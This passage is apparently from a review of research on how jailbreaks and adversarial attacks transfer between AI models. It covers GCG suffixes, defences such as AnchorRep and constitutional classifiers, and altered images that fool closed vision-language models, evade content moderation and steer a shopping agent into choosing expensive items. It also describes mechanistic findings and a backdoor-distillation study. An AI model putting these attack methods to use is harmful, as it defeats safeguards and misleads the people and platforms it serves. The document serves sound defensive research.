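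AnchorRep directly targets transfer, on the premise that attacks move between models because the models represent harmful requests in similar ways. It trains the defended model to represent these requests differently from a second, unchanged model called the anchor. The training does this by lowering the two models' CKA on harmful requests. CKA measures how closely two models agree on which requests are similar to one another, from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for identical ones. Other parts of the training encourage refusals and keep ordinary answers as they were. The training requires 30 harmful requests and no examples of attacks.

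On five open models, at most 1.1% of transferred suffixes worked after this training, and the models did not garble harmless answers. Most of the gain was on Mistral, which had been the easiest target. In a second test with requests from HarmBench, the success rate on Mistral fell from 11.8% to 2%. It stayed at 0.4% on Llama 3 and rose slightly on a Qwen model, from 5.4% to 6.4%.

Wertheizer and colleagues checked apparently successful attacks by hand and did not count answers with no usable content, which they call "hollow compliance". One such answer described an impossible mind-reading machine. Excluding these answers is reasonable, for the reasons Souly and colleagues gave in 2024, but the defence's own designers decided which answers were hollow.

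Direct attacks remained much more successful than transferred ones. GCG run directly on the protected models still worked on 40% of requests to Mistral, down from 76%, and on 54% of requests to Vicuna, down from 86%. TAP succeeded on 58% of requests to Mistral both with and without the defence. The defence therefore suits a company that keeps its weights private better than one that publishes them. The premise that attacks transfer more between models with similar representations is also less well supported than the results. Similarity and transfer were strongly correlated among models of the same family (0.91), but the correlation between families was negative.

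In the same project, Wertheizer and colleagues took 15 GCG suffixes and tried each on 29 requests it had not been made for, using an unprotected Mistral. Suffixes whose search had ended with a high loss, which would normally count as failures, worked on 71.3% of the new requests, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss. The researchers suspect that a long search fits a suffix too closely to its original request. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had similarly found that success on closed models peaked halfway through a search.

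However, there were only fifteen suffixes, and they came from different models and requests, which could explain the gap. In a better-controlled test, the researchers stopped searches at different points. Suffixes from 10 steps worked on 30% of other requests and those from 500 steps worked on 36%, so more optimization helped slightly. Both tests suggest that much of a suffix's general effect appears early. This may apply mainly to weakly protected models, since on Llama 3 and Vicuna such suffixes worked on fewer than 1% of other requests.

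### What reached closed products

Testing is the best publicly documented of the ways open-model research could have influenced closed products. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks, including TAP, which came from academic research, against past, current and future versions of Gemini. An appendix tests a perplexity filter, a defence from open-model research, and cites *Baseline Defenses* for it. Some of the attacks in that test came from Gemma 2, Google's own open-weight model, and were then tried on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper does not show that Google put the filter into a product.

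Shi and colleagues at Google used what they learned from the attacks to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 itself on adversarial examples. They report that this made the model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They don't think training will be enough, and cite Ilyas and colleagues' work on image classifiers among the reasons. They studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

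OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model from 2024, reports results on StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues, who had used both open and closed models in their experiments. The evidence about OpenAI's defences is weaker, since Kolter could only guess what the company had changed in ChatGPT in 2023.

Anthropic's main published defence, from early 2025, is its constitutional classifiers, separate models that check what a user sends and what Claude writes back. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. On 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack a prototype, and in more than 3,000 hours none of them found a universal jailbreak that got full answers to all ten forbidden questions. When a later version was open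 to the public for a week, participants did find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In January 2026 it described a successor that evaluates each answer together with the question and uses checks on Claude's internal activations, which take little compute, to select conversations for closer examination.

Open-model research plausibly shaped Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, a problem that Zou and colleagues had made prominent, and outside researchers had used open weights to develop filter models and checks on activations. But Anthropic has full access to its own models and could have reached the same design without that research. Most of the evidence that the classifiers work also comes from people attacking Claude directly. The classifiers are therefore better described as part of a shared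 line of research than as a method Anthropic took from open models.

Three researchers who worked on GCG have also taken roles at companies that develop closed models. Milad Nasr was at OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini was at Anthropic when they published the attacks on 12 defences. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and leads its safety and security committee.

Kolter, Fredrikson and Zou also founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security and tests models for their developers. On its website, Kolter and his co-authors present GCG as their team's work and say that it set off "a gold rush of research" into jailbreaks and defences. Anthropic has published results from Gray Swan's tests, including the prompt injection rates for Claude Opus 4.5 given earlier. The company also runs public competitions in which people try to break AI agents. Four of the six people who published GCG (Zou,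 Zifan Wang, Fredrikson and Kolter) co-wrote a 2026 paper on one of these competitions. Participants attack the closed models directly, so this part of the business no longer depends on open weights, although it grew out of research on open models.

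## 2024 to 2026: images altered on open models and shown to closed ones

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that altered images jailbroke open chat models much more easily than adversarial text did. Once ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accepted images, the obvious next step was to alter an image using an open model and upload it to a closed one.

Some altered images are meant to jailbreak a model, while others are meant to cause misperception, where the model describes or acts on something that isn't in the picture. Researchers who tried to transfer jailbreak images in 2024 mostly failed, but images that cause misperception now usually work on the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

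### Jailbreak images that did not transfer

In July 2024, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues reported the largest of these attempts in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. The team used more than 40 open vision-language models, which are chat models that accept pictures, and had built 18 of them itself. It adjusted an image's pixels to make the models more likely to give harmful answers to a whole set of requests. Each pixel could take any value, so the changes could be visible. The team used Claude 3 Opus to rate how harmful and how useful the replies were.

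The attack always worked on the source model in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training, and a single image worked on many different requests. The same image had almost no effect on other models, even models that shared the source's vision encoder or language model.

Zou and colleagues had searched for suffixes on several models at once, so Schaeffer and colleagues searched for images on sets of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its set and failed on every model outside it. Oddly, jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. The researchers suspected that an image gives the search too much freedom, and later work on transfer took up this idea.

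The researchers then made the task easier by using four closely related models. All four started from the same vision encoder, language model and connector (the layers that pass the encoder's output to the language model), and differed only in how much extra data they saw in training. An image computed on the first model raised the judge's score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. Further training weakened the effect. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data raised the score on the same model after three passes only from 30% to about 40%.

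The image transferred well only when the team used eight near-copies of the target as source models, and an attacker who wants to jailbreak Claude has no near-copies of it. Even with the near-copies, the image failed on a version of the target whose makers had first trained the connector by itself.

Strong refusals in the targets can't explain these failures, because building a vision-language model tends to undo some of the language model's safety training. The study tested transfer only to open models, not closed ones. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they say a better search might have found some. Javier Rando and colleagues independently found that image jailbreaks do not transfer.

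### Making a model see a different picture

Most attacks that cause misperception use CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. OpenAI trained the two together on captioned pictures, so that a photo of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" produce similar lists of numbers. Many open vision-language models use the image encoder from CLIP or a related model.

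The attacker starts with an ordinary photo and picks a second picture, the decoy, that the model should see instead. The search looks for a small change to the photo that moves its representation in the encoder towards the decoy's. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, write the problem in one line, which in slightly simpler notation is:

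minimise Σₘ D(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x′)), with no entry of δ larger than ε in size

Here *x* is the photo, *x′* the decoy and *δ* the change. Each *fₘ* is one of the source encoders, and *D* measures how far apart two representations are. The limit *ε* is usually 16/255, which means the attack can shift each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. People rarely notice this in a busy photo, though it can show up as faint texture in a clear sky.

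The formula doesn't address refusals. The target is asked to interpret a picture, which isn't a forbidden request, so its refusal training doesn't apply. The attack descends from the 2016 chosen-label attacks on image classifiers, but the attacker chooses a whole picture instead of a label.

### Results on closed models

Researchers measure success in much the same way across these papers. The target model describes both the altered photo and the decoy, and a language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a success. (Jia and colleagues, whose judge was GPT-4o, also count a score of exactly 0.5.)

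The table shows success rates in per cent for two attacks from autumn 2026, each tested with a limit of 16/255. O-Attack comes from *One Attack to Fool Them All*, which Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published in September. Jia and colleagues published IAU-FOA in October. Both teams used 1,000 pairs of pictures.

| Target model | O-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 69.6 |
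| GPT-5.6 Luna | not reported | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not reported | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | 61.4 |
| Claude 4.6 | 81.6 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not reported | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not reported | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 80.9 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | not reported | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not reported | 81.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85.7 | not reported |

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on the five newest models (the three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash). It averaged 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack on the same models.

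The results for "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini 3.1" come from models that are not the largest in their families. Jia and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the references in the O-Attack paper point to the same two. However, Opus 4.8 resisted attacks no better than Sonnet 4.6.

O-Attack's headline average of 77.1% covers ten models, including some with open weights, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The four closed models in the table average about 81%, so including open-weight models did not inflate the overall figure. Of the 24 models that Nie and colleagues tested, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 was the most resistant, at 49.2%.

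Smaller changes work less often. Across six of the models, O-Attack's average success rate was 81.4% with a limit of 16/255, 67.3% with 12/255 and 47.7% with 8/255. The changes affect answers to questions as well as descriptions. When Nie and colleagues asked the models specific questions about the photos, the average accuracy score fell from 60.7% on the originals to 16.1% on the altered versions.

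### How much similarity counts as success

A threshold of 0.5 is fairly generous. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, print the instructions they gave their judge. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 are for descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details, and scores from 0.8 to 0.9 are for descriptions that are closely related. The team also reported how often its attack succeeded, in per cent, under stricter thresholds:

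| Similarity required | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 69.2 | 76.5 |
| 0.6 | 81.4 | 40.8 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 60.0 |
| 0.7 | 73.7 | 31.8 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 25.5 | 25.0 | 30.7 |

On GPT-5.4, more than two-thirds of the successes disappear between the first row and the last, so the attack usually conveys the main subject but often not the rest of the scene. That is enough to make a weapon pass as a kitchen tool, but not to make the model read a particular document. The lower threshold is still strict enough that unrelated descriptions don't pass by luck, since two older attacks scored 1% or less on every closed model under the same judge.

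Results for the same attack also vary between teams. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MPCAttack, and three teams tested it on Gemini 3.1 with the same limit on changes to the image. It succeeded 62.5% of the time for Wang and colleagues, 67.5% for Jia and colleagues and 77.6% for Nie and colleagues. Differences in the images, the judge or the wording of the prompt could explain this variation. A ten-point gap between O-Attack and IAU-FOA therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

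The choice of reference description can matter even more. Li and colleagues reported a success rate of 88.0% on GPT-5 with their main set of pictures and 24.8% with a second set from Flickr. They scored the second set by comparing GPT-5's description of the altered photo with human-written captions of the decoy, instead of with GPT-5's own description of the decoy. Each decoy had five captions that stressed different things, and the researchers think this lowered the scores. If so, the attack may have worked about as well on both sets, but the experiment can't confirm this.

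Several teams have run MPCAttack on successive generations of models, which also gives a rough idea of how resistance has changed. On OpenAI's models, its success rate fell from 88.0% on GPT-5 to about 40% on GPT-5.4 and between 25% and 32% on the GPT-5.6 models. On Anthropic's, it rose from 8.2% on Claude 3.5 to between 62% and 77% on Claude 4.6, and was 68.3% on Claude Opus 5. The teams' methods differ, but not by enough to explain the rise on Anthropic's models.

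None of these papers explains why the two companies' models moved in opposite directions. A change of vision encoder could explain it, but neither company says which encoder it uses. OpenAI's gains also look partly specific to the older attack, since IAU-FOA raised the success rate on all three GPT-5.6 models back above 55%.

### CLIP and the effect of more source models

O-Attack uses only three versions of CLIP as its source models. Li and colleagues used CLIP with two other kinds of encoder, and found that leaving out CLIP hurt transfer the most. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of the same general type, also weakened the attack.

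Attacks made on CLIP probably transfer so well because other encoders represent images in similar ways. Nie and colleagues compared CLIP with the vision encoders of two open chat models using CKA, the measure of similarity that the AnchorRep defence tries to lower. Several of the later layers were considerably similar, sometimes more so than the final output. Earlier attacks had matched only the final output. O-Attack also matches these later layers, which accounts for some of its strength.

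A model with a different encoder is harder to attack. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, report that an attack succeeded 82% of the time on an encoder from the CLIP family, but only 39% to 52% of the time on three alternative encoders. They call this check preliminary.

CLIP's weights have been public since 2021, and attacks computed on them work on closed models from 2026. This matters for the dispute over open weights because anyone could still use CLIP to compute attacks if a company stopped releasing open chat models.

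Using more source models helps up to a point. O-Attack's average success rate across six targets was 60.0% with one source encoder, 81.4% with three, and 82.2% with four, though the last gain is too small to mean much. The method matters at least as much as the number of encoders, because O-Attack with one encoder did better than the earlier version of IAU-FOA with three, which succeeded 46.2% of the time.

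Qian and Kang found a similar pattern with an AI shopping agent. They altered the picture of an expensive product so that the agent would choose it over a cheap one, and tested the result on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. When they computed the change on a single open vision-language model, the attack worked in 13% or 16% of cases, depending on the model. When they computed it on both models together, the rate was 41%. Even if the two single-model attacks had worked in entirely different cases, trying both would have succeeded only 29% of the time, so the joint search found changes that neither model alone had led to.

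With more source models, the rate was 43% to 45%. Qian and Kang describe their figures as descriptive percentages, not formal estimates. With 200 test cases, sampling error alone is about seven points either way, so the last few points of improvement could easily be chance, but the jump from 16% to 41% is too large for that.

Using two source models helped the shopping attack a lot, while using eight did nothing for jailbreak images. The shopping attack has two parts. One raises the probability that the source models will click on the expensive product, so it targets a model's output, as a jailbreak image does. The other moves the product's representation towards those of cheap goods, much as the CLIP attacks do. On an open agent, each part alone succeeded less than half the time, and together they succeeded 82% of the time. One possible explanation is that the second part accounts for most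 of the attack's success on closed models, but the study doesn't report testing the parts separately on GPT-4o.

### What misperception can do

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack against content moderation by asking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe originals, but only 9.1% after O-Attack had altered them. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. In one case, a model described a violent picture as people walking near a wall.

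These were general chat models acting as moderators, and a platform's own moderation system might do better or worse. But companies do use such models to sort images, and someone who wants to post a forbidden picture only needs the model to misclassify it while people still see the original. An attacker should also be able to alter a harmless picture so that the system blocks whoever posts it, though Nie and colleagues did not test this.

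An attack on an agent harms the person the agent works for. In Qian and Kang's scenario, a dishonest merchant alters a product photo so that an agent told to buy the cheapest item picks an expensive one instead. Each of the 200 cases showed one item priced at $10 to $50 and another at $200 to $2,000. The changes to the photo stayed within 8/255, half the usual limit. The closed models chose the expensive item 2% of the time without an attack, but the altered photo raised this to 41% for GPT-4o, 39% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

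The rates would probably be lower in a real shop. The models only had to pick a place to click on a single screenshot, and could not open the product page or notice the total at checkout. The attacker also knew the page layout in advance, which a merchant who uploads a photo may not. All three models were already old when the study came out. A visible "Best Deal" label on the picture, which requires no computation, also fooled GPT-4o 19% of the time. The advantage of altered pixels is that a shopper or a platform's staff would see nothing wrong.

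More reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model. O-Attack worked on GPT-5.5 64% of the time with reasoning off and 70% with high reasoning effort. In one example, the attack failed when the model answered directly and succeeded when it reasoned first. This may be because the model still reasons from its encoder's output.

Cleaning up the picture before the model processes it helps somewhat. Jia and colleagues tested six clean-up methods on six closed models. JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%. The best method, which uses a trained network to remove such alterations, lowered it to 58.7%. These tests used 100 pairs of pictures. On the full 1,000 pairs, the success rate without clean-up was 75.0% for the same models, so the drops are more informative than the rates. The tests also didn't include attacks designed to get around the clean-up.

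Checking the facts separately works better. Qian and Kang tested a defence that verifies the price before the agent acts. It cut their attack's success rate on the open agent from 82% to 12%, and to 9% when combined with a vision encoder trained to resist alterations. With these defences, the agent made the right choice in only 87% to 88% of ordinary cases, down from 96%. The attack succeeded 13% of the time against an agent that read the page's underlying code instead of a screenshot, because the code gives the price as text.

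## 2025: explanations of why some attacks transfer

By 2025, researchers had measured many transfer rates but could not predict new ones. Zou and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that suffixes found on Vicuna worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Kolter later gave more weight to shared training data. If either explanation is right, attacks should transfer best between models that process text in similar ways. Anyone with the weights of both models can test this.

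### Model similarity

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 ready-made jailbreak methods to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, which gave 10,329 attack prompts. They ran each prompt ten times on every model, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much real help it gave.

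They summarised the ten scores in two ways:

strength on the source model = average of the ten scores

success on the target model = highest of the ten scores

An attack counted as successful if its highest score reached 0.5, which is a lenient standard because one bad answer in ten is enough.

To measure similarity, they fed 10,000 harmless instructions to both models and recorded the numbers that each model computed for each instruction, about 80% of the way through its layers. For every instruction they then listed the 100 others with the closest numbers, its nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their lists:

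similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on at least one list

If the two lists share 50 of their 100 entries on average, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Two unrelated lists would share about one entry, for a similarity of 0.005. The researchers used harmless instructions so that the measure wouldn't just reflect similar refusal training.

They then checked how well an attack's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They used AUROC, the probability that a random attack that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a random attack that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. For each pair of models, they averaged the two scores they got by using each model as the source.

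No highly similar pair had a low value. Less similar pairs varied, and some had high values too. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of those, and three were successive versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

The statistic measures how well attacks are ranked, not how often they work. A target could resist nearly every attack and still get a high value if the few that succeeded were among the strongest on the source model. Angell and colleagues also chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which inflates the result. Similar models often share a developer, training data and refusal training, any of which could alone cause the transfer.

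### Training a source model to resemble its target

To find out whether similarity matters in its own right, the researchers changed it. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained each source model to imitate its target, as follows:

1. They collected the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions.
2. They collected 5,120 refusals from the source model itself, ten for each of 512 harmful requests, because training on harmless material alone can weaken a model's refusals.
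3. They trained the source model on both sets for a single pass.
4. They compared how well attacks transferred from the source to the target before, during and after the training.

The source model was never trained on the target's answers to harmful requests, but its similarity to the target still rose, mostly early in training. With Gemma 2 27B as the target and Qwen 2.5 14B as the source, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models' lists shared about 59% of their neighbours, up from about 44%. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Among the 20 original models, the researchers had rarely seen a similarity above 0.5.

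Transfer improved in all three pairs. Attacks that were strong on the source model scored higher on the target after the training, whatever cut-off the researchers used for "strong". They also ran GCG on the source models before and after the training, and the suffixes found on the trained versions transferred better.

This test is close to the one Zou and colleagues had proposed, but stricter in one respect. Vicuna was trained on conversations that included some of ChatGPT's refusals, so it could have copied both the refusals and their weak points. Here the source model was trained only on the target's ordinary answers, and attacks on it still transferred better.

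The experiment has limitations. Similarity rose quickly and levelled off, while transfer followed a different curve. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. The set of "strong" attacks also changed with the source model. If the training made a source harder to jailbreak, fewer but better attacks would pass the cut-off, which alone could raise their average score on the target.

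All the targets were open models, so applying the result to closed models is an inference. Only Anthropic could measure how similar Llama is to Claude, because that requires access to Claude's internal numbers. But the training needs only the target's answers, which a closed model's interface provides. The 52,000 requests are harmless, so a filter for harmful requests would not block them. Angell and colleagues conclude that better refusal training cannot fix this weakness, and they recommend separate filters, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers.

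Results on closed models fit the distillation idea only loosely. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a suffix computed on Vicuna worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. Vicuna's imitation of ChatGPT could explain the difference, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the oldest of the four targets, and Huang and colleagues had found that an early Mistral model was a better source than Vicuna for attacks on GPT-3.5.

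An imitation may also copy some weaknesses better than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports experiments with teacher models that had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse. Student models trained on the teachers' text picked up broad traits, such as behaviour related to particular benchmarks, but little of the backdoor. Students trained on the teachers' token probabilities could pick up substantially more of the backdoor. The result suggests that an imitation trained on a chatbot's text will share its general habits more reliably than its rare quirks, though a backdoor is different from a jailbreak.

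### What similarity leaves out

Similarity between two models is symmetric, but attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. Wertheizer and colleagues computed 100 suffixes on each of a large set of open models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. The suffixes from Llama 3 worked on 31 of 100 requests to Mistral, while those from Mistral worked on 2 of 100 requests to Llama 3. The difference arises because Mistral is easier to jailbreak. Even the suffixes computed on Llama 3 worked on only 5 of 100 requests to Llama 3 itself.

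In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Sarah Ball, Niki Hasrati and colleagues, including Kolter, found the same kind of asymmetry, with suffixes transferring better from Llama 3.2 to a less resistant Qwen model than in the other direction. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, which hid such differences.

Differences in resistance might also explain why Wertheizer and colleagues found that similarity and transfer went together within model families but not between them. The correlation between families was negative on all four similarity measures, ranging from −0.30 to −0.69. If some families are much easier to jailbreak than others, that difference could easily outweigh any effect of similarity.

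Their defence, AnchorRep, makes transferred attacks fail, but the experiment doesn't show that reducing similarity between models is what stops them. AnchorRep trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from another model, and its other parts encourage refusals. The researchers also trained a version of Mistral with only those other parts. Its similarity to the other model on harmful requests was 0.58, compared with 0.28 under the full method, yet transferred suffixes never worked on it. However, its refusals of harmless questions that sounded risky rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 under the full method, so reducing similarity did make the defence more usable.

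Du and colleagues report a possible counterexample. Suffixes computed on an open model mostly stopped working once the model had a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of the original ones, even though the two versions presumably still had much in common. However, the adapter was probably the researchers' own defence, Snare, designed to disrupt suffixes, so an ordinary adapter might not have the same effect.

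### Attacks on the input and attacks on the internals

Two models that behave identically can store information differently. In October 2025, Isha Gupta and four colleagues used this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* to explain why text suffixes can transfer while the image jailbreaks tested by Schaeffer and colleagues did not.

In an invented example, a tiny network turns its input into two internal numbers, (a, b), and outputs the first one, a. A second tiny network stores the same information rotated by a quarter turn, as (−b, a), and outputs its second number, which is also a. Both networks give the same output for every input, so any change an attacker makes to the input has the same effect on both outputs. But if the attacker adds 1 to the first internal number in each network, the first network's output rises by 1 and the second's doesn't change.

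The proof extends this to any number of dimensions. Write φ(x) for the first network's internal numbers on input *x*, and *w* for the weights that turn them into an output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network stores Q⁻¹φ(x), where *Q* is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and its output weights are Qᵀw. The two rotations cancel, so it computes the same function as the first network. Adding the same change δ to each network's internal values shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are equal only if Q happens to leave that product unchanged.

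For a given size of change, the best attack on the first network points in the same direction as *w*. The fraction of its effect that survives in the second network is then

R = w · Qw / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated copy. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so *R* is close to zero. If *H* is the number of dimensions, its average size is approximately √(2/(πH)).

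For *H* = 4,096, a common width for a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the formula gives √(2/(3.1416 × 4,096)), or about 0.012. On average, then, about 1.2% of the effect survives, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way for the attacker. As models get wider, this average falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of *H* (it is about 2.5% at 1,024 dimensions), but the chance of strong transfer falls much faster. At 4,096 dimensions, the proof shows that the chance of even a tenth of the effect surviving is less than three in a billion.

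Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. Among ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, changes to the pixels transferred far better than changes to the internal numbers. The occasional exceptions were at the first layer, where the networks may have had less room to diverge.

For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, lists of numbers that an attacker can adjust freely and feed into the model in place of tokens. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model did almost nothing to other models of the same width. They did transfer among 13 versions of a small Llama 3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on three datasets, often working as well on other versions as on the one they came from.

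The researchers measured similarity in two ways. Cosine similarity, which compares the models' internal numbers directly, was above 0.9 between the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between independently developed models. CKA, which ignores rotation, was above 0.99 between the fine-tuned versions, but it also reached 0.99 for some of the independent pairs. Two models can therefore represent almost exactly the same inputs as alike while storing that information in unrelated coordinates. The nearest-neighbour measure of Angell and colleagues also ignores rotation. A high CKA or nearest-neighbour score is a reason to expect text attacks to transfer, but not attacks on internal numbers.

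Even for text, the proof guarantees transfer only between models that compute the same function, and no two independently trained chatbots do. When Gupta and colleagues computed suffixes on two vision-language models and tried them on 14 others, the same suffix could work on every request to one model and on no requests to another. Transfer tended to be stronger when the target was built on a language model from the same family as the sources.

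### How this fits the image attacks that reach closed models

Gupta and colleagues argue that, for most vision-language models, an image acts more like a change to the model's internals than like an input, so the proof may not predict that image jailbreaks transfer as well as text ones. The vision encoder and the connector turn the picture into numbers and insert them among the language model's own, and each model's developers train the connector separately. No two of the models the researchers compared represented pictures similarly after the connector.

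They tested this by skipping the encoder and the connector and computing a change directly on the numbers entering the language model. That change transferred to other models, which suggests that the connector is the obstacle. This would also explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' best jailbreak image failed on a version of the target with a differently trained connector.

But altered images now make GPT, Claude and Gemini models describe things that aren't in the picture, often more than half the time. Both findings can hold if transfer depends on the attack's goal rather than on whether it alters pixels. A jailbreak image works by feeding an unusual set of numbers to one particular language model, and another model's connector will turn the same pixels into different numbers. An attack computed on CLIP only has to make a photo look like a different picture. The makers of every vision-language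 model train its encoder and connector to recognise what a picture shows. So if encoders in general mistake the altered photo for that other picture, the closed model's connector will pass the mistake on to its language model.

This explanation is an inference, because Gupta and colleagues did not test attacks of the second kind on closed models. It fits the gains from using several source encoders, which should favour changes that many encoders represent similarly. Gupta and colleagues also warn that attacks on internals may not stay confined to one model. These attacks could start to transfer if larger models converge on similar representations, as some researchers believe.

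### What a suffix does inside a model

Similarity between models helps predict which ones an attack can transfer between, but some suffixes work much more widely than others across the same set of models. Two studies from 2025 examined the internals of open models to find out why.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues based their explanation on the refusal direction, the direction in a model's internal activations associated with refusing. For each of four open models, they computed 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination, they measured how strongly the plain request pointed along the refusal direction, how far the suffix pushed the activations in the opposite direction, and how far it moved them in all other directions.

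The push was the most consistent predictor of success. In a statistical model that included all three measures, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by about 37 on Llama 2. On Vicuna, the request mattered more than the push, and requests that strongly triggered the refusal direction were much harder to jailbreak. Movement in other directions helped on two of the models and hurt on the other two. It made little difference whether the new request resembled the one used to compute the suffix.

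Almost all of this concerns transfer from one request to another on the same model. The researchers examined transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. A stronger push was again associated with more success when suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. So few suffixes worked in the other direction that no measure was a significant predictor of success.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Matan Ben-Tov, Mor Geva and Mahmood Sharif studied attention, the part of a language model that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the model's reply begins. The researchers found that effective GCG suffixes supply most of the information that reaches these tokens, crowding out the harmful request.

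They measured this by dividing what attention adds at the last fixed token into shares, one for each part of the prompt, that sum to 1. GCG suffixes had a share more than 1.5 times that of other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. Across 350 suffixes on Gemma 2, those with a larger share tended to work on more requests (a correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer). The pattern held even among only the attempts that the model refused, so it isn't just a result of the attack succeeding.

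The two accounts may describe the same event. If a suffix draws the model's attention away from the request, less information about the request reaches the point where the model starts its answer, and the activations should point less strongly towards refusal. Both accounts also predict that a good suffix will work on unrelated requests, which matches Ball and colleagues' finding that similarity between requests has a small effect. The accounts differ over handwritten jailbreaks, which capture much less attention than GCG suffixes but still often work, so captured attention cannot be the whole explanation for jailbreaks in general.

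Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their account more directly by intervening in the model. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens. Nearly all the jailbreaks then failed, whereas few failed when they blocked the suffix's other routes. Most suffixes still depended on the route to the fixed tokens when the researchers started the reply with an agreeable phrase, so the suffix does more than produce the word "Sure". The researchers also took failed attacks and copied in what attention had added at the fixed tokens in a successful attack with the same request. Most of the failed attacks then worked.

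They also tried to strengthen the effect by changing GCG's search to favour suffixes that capture attention. To weaken it, they took the 1% of attention contributions with the highest scores, from anywhere in the user's message, and cut them to a tenth of their size while the model was answering. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Average suffix, ordinary GCG | Average suffix, search favours attention | Test attacks, unchanged model | Test attacks, contributions cut |
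|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2 | 20.9 | 60.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1 | 38.6 | 60.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 9.5 | 60.0 | 23.7 |

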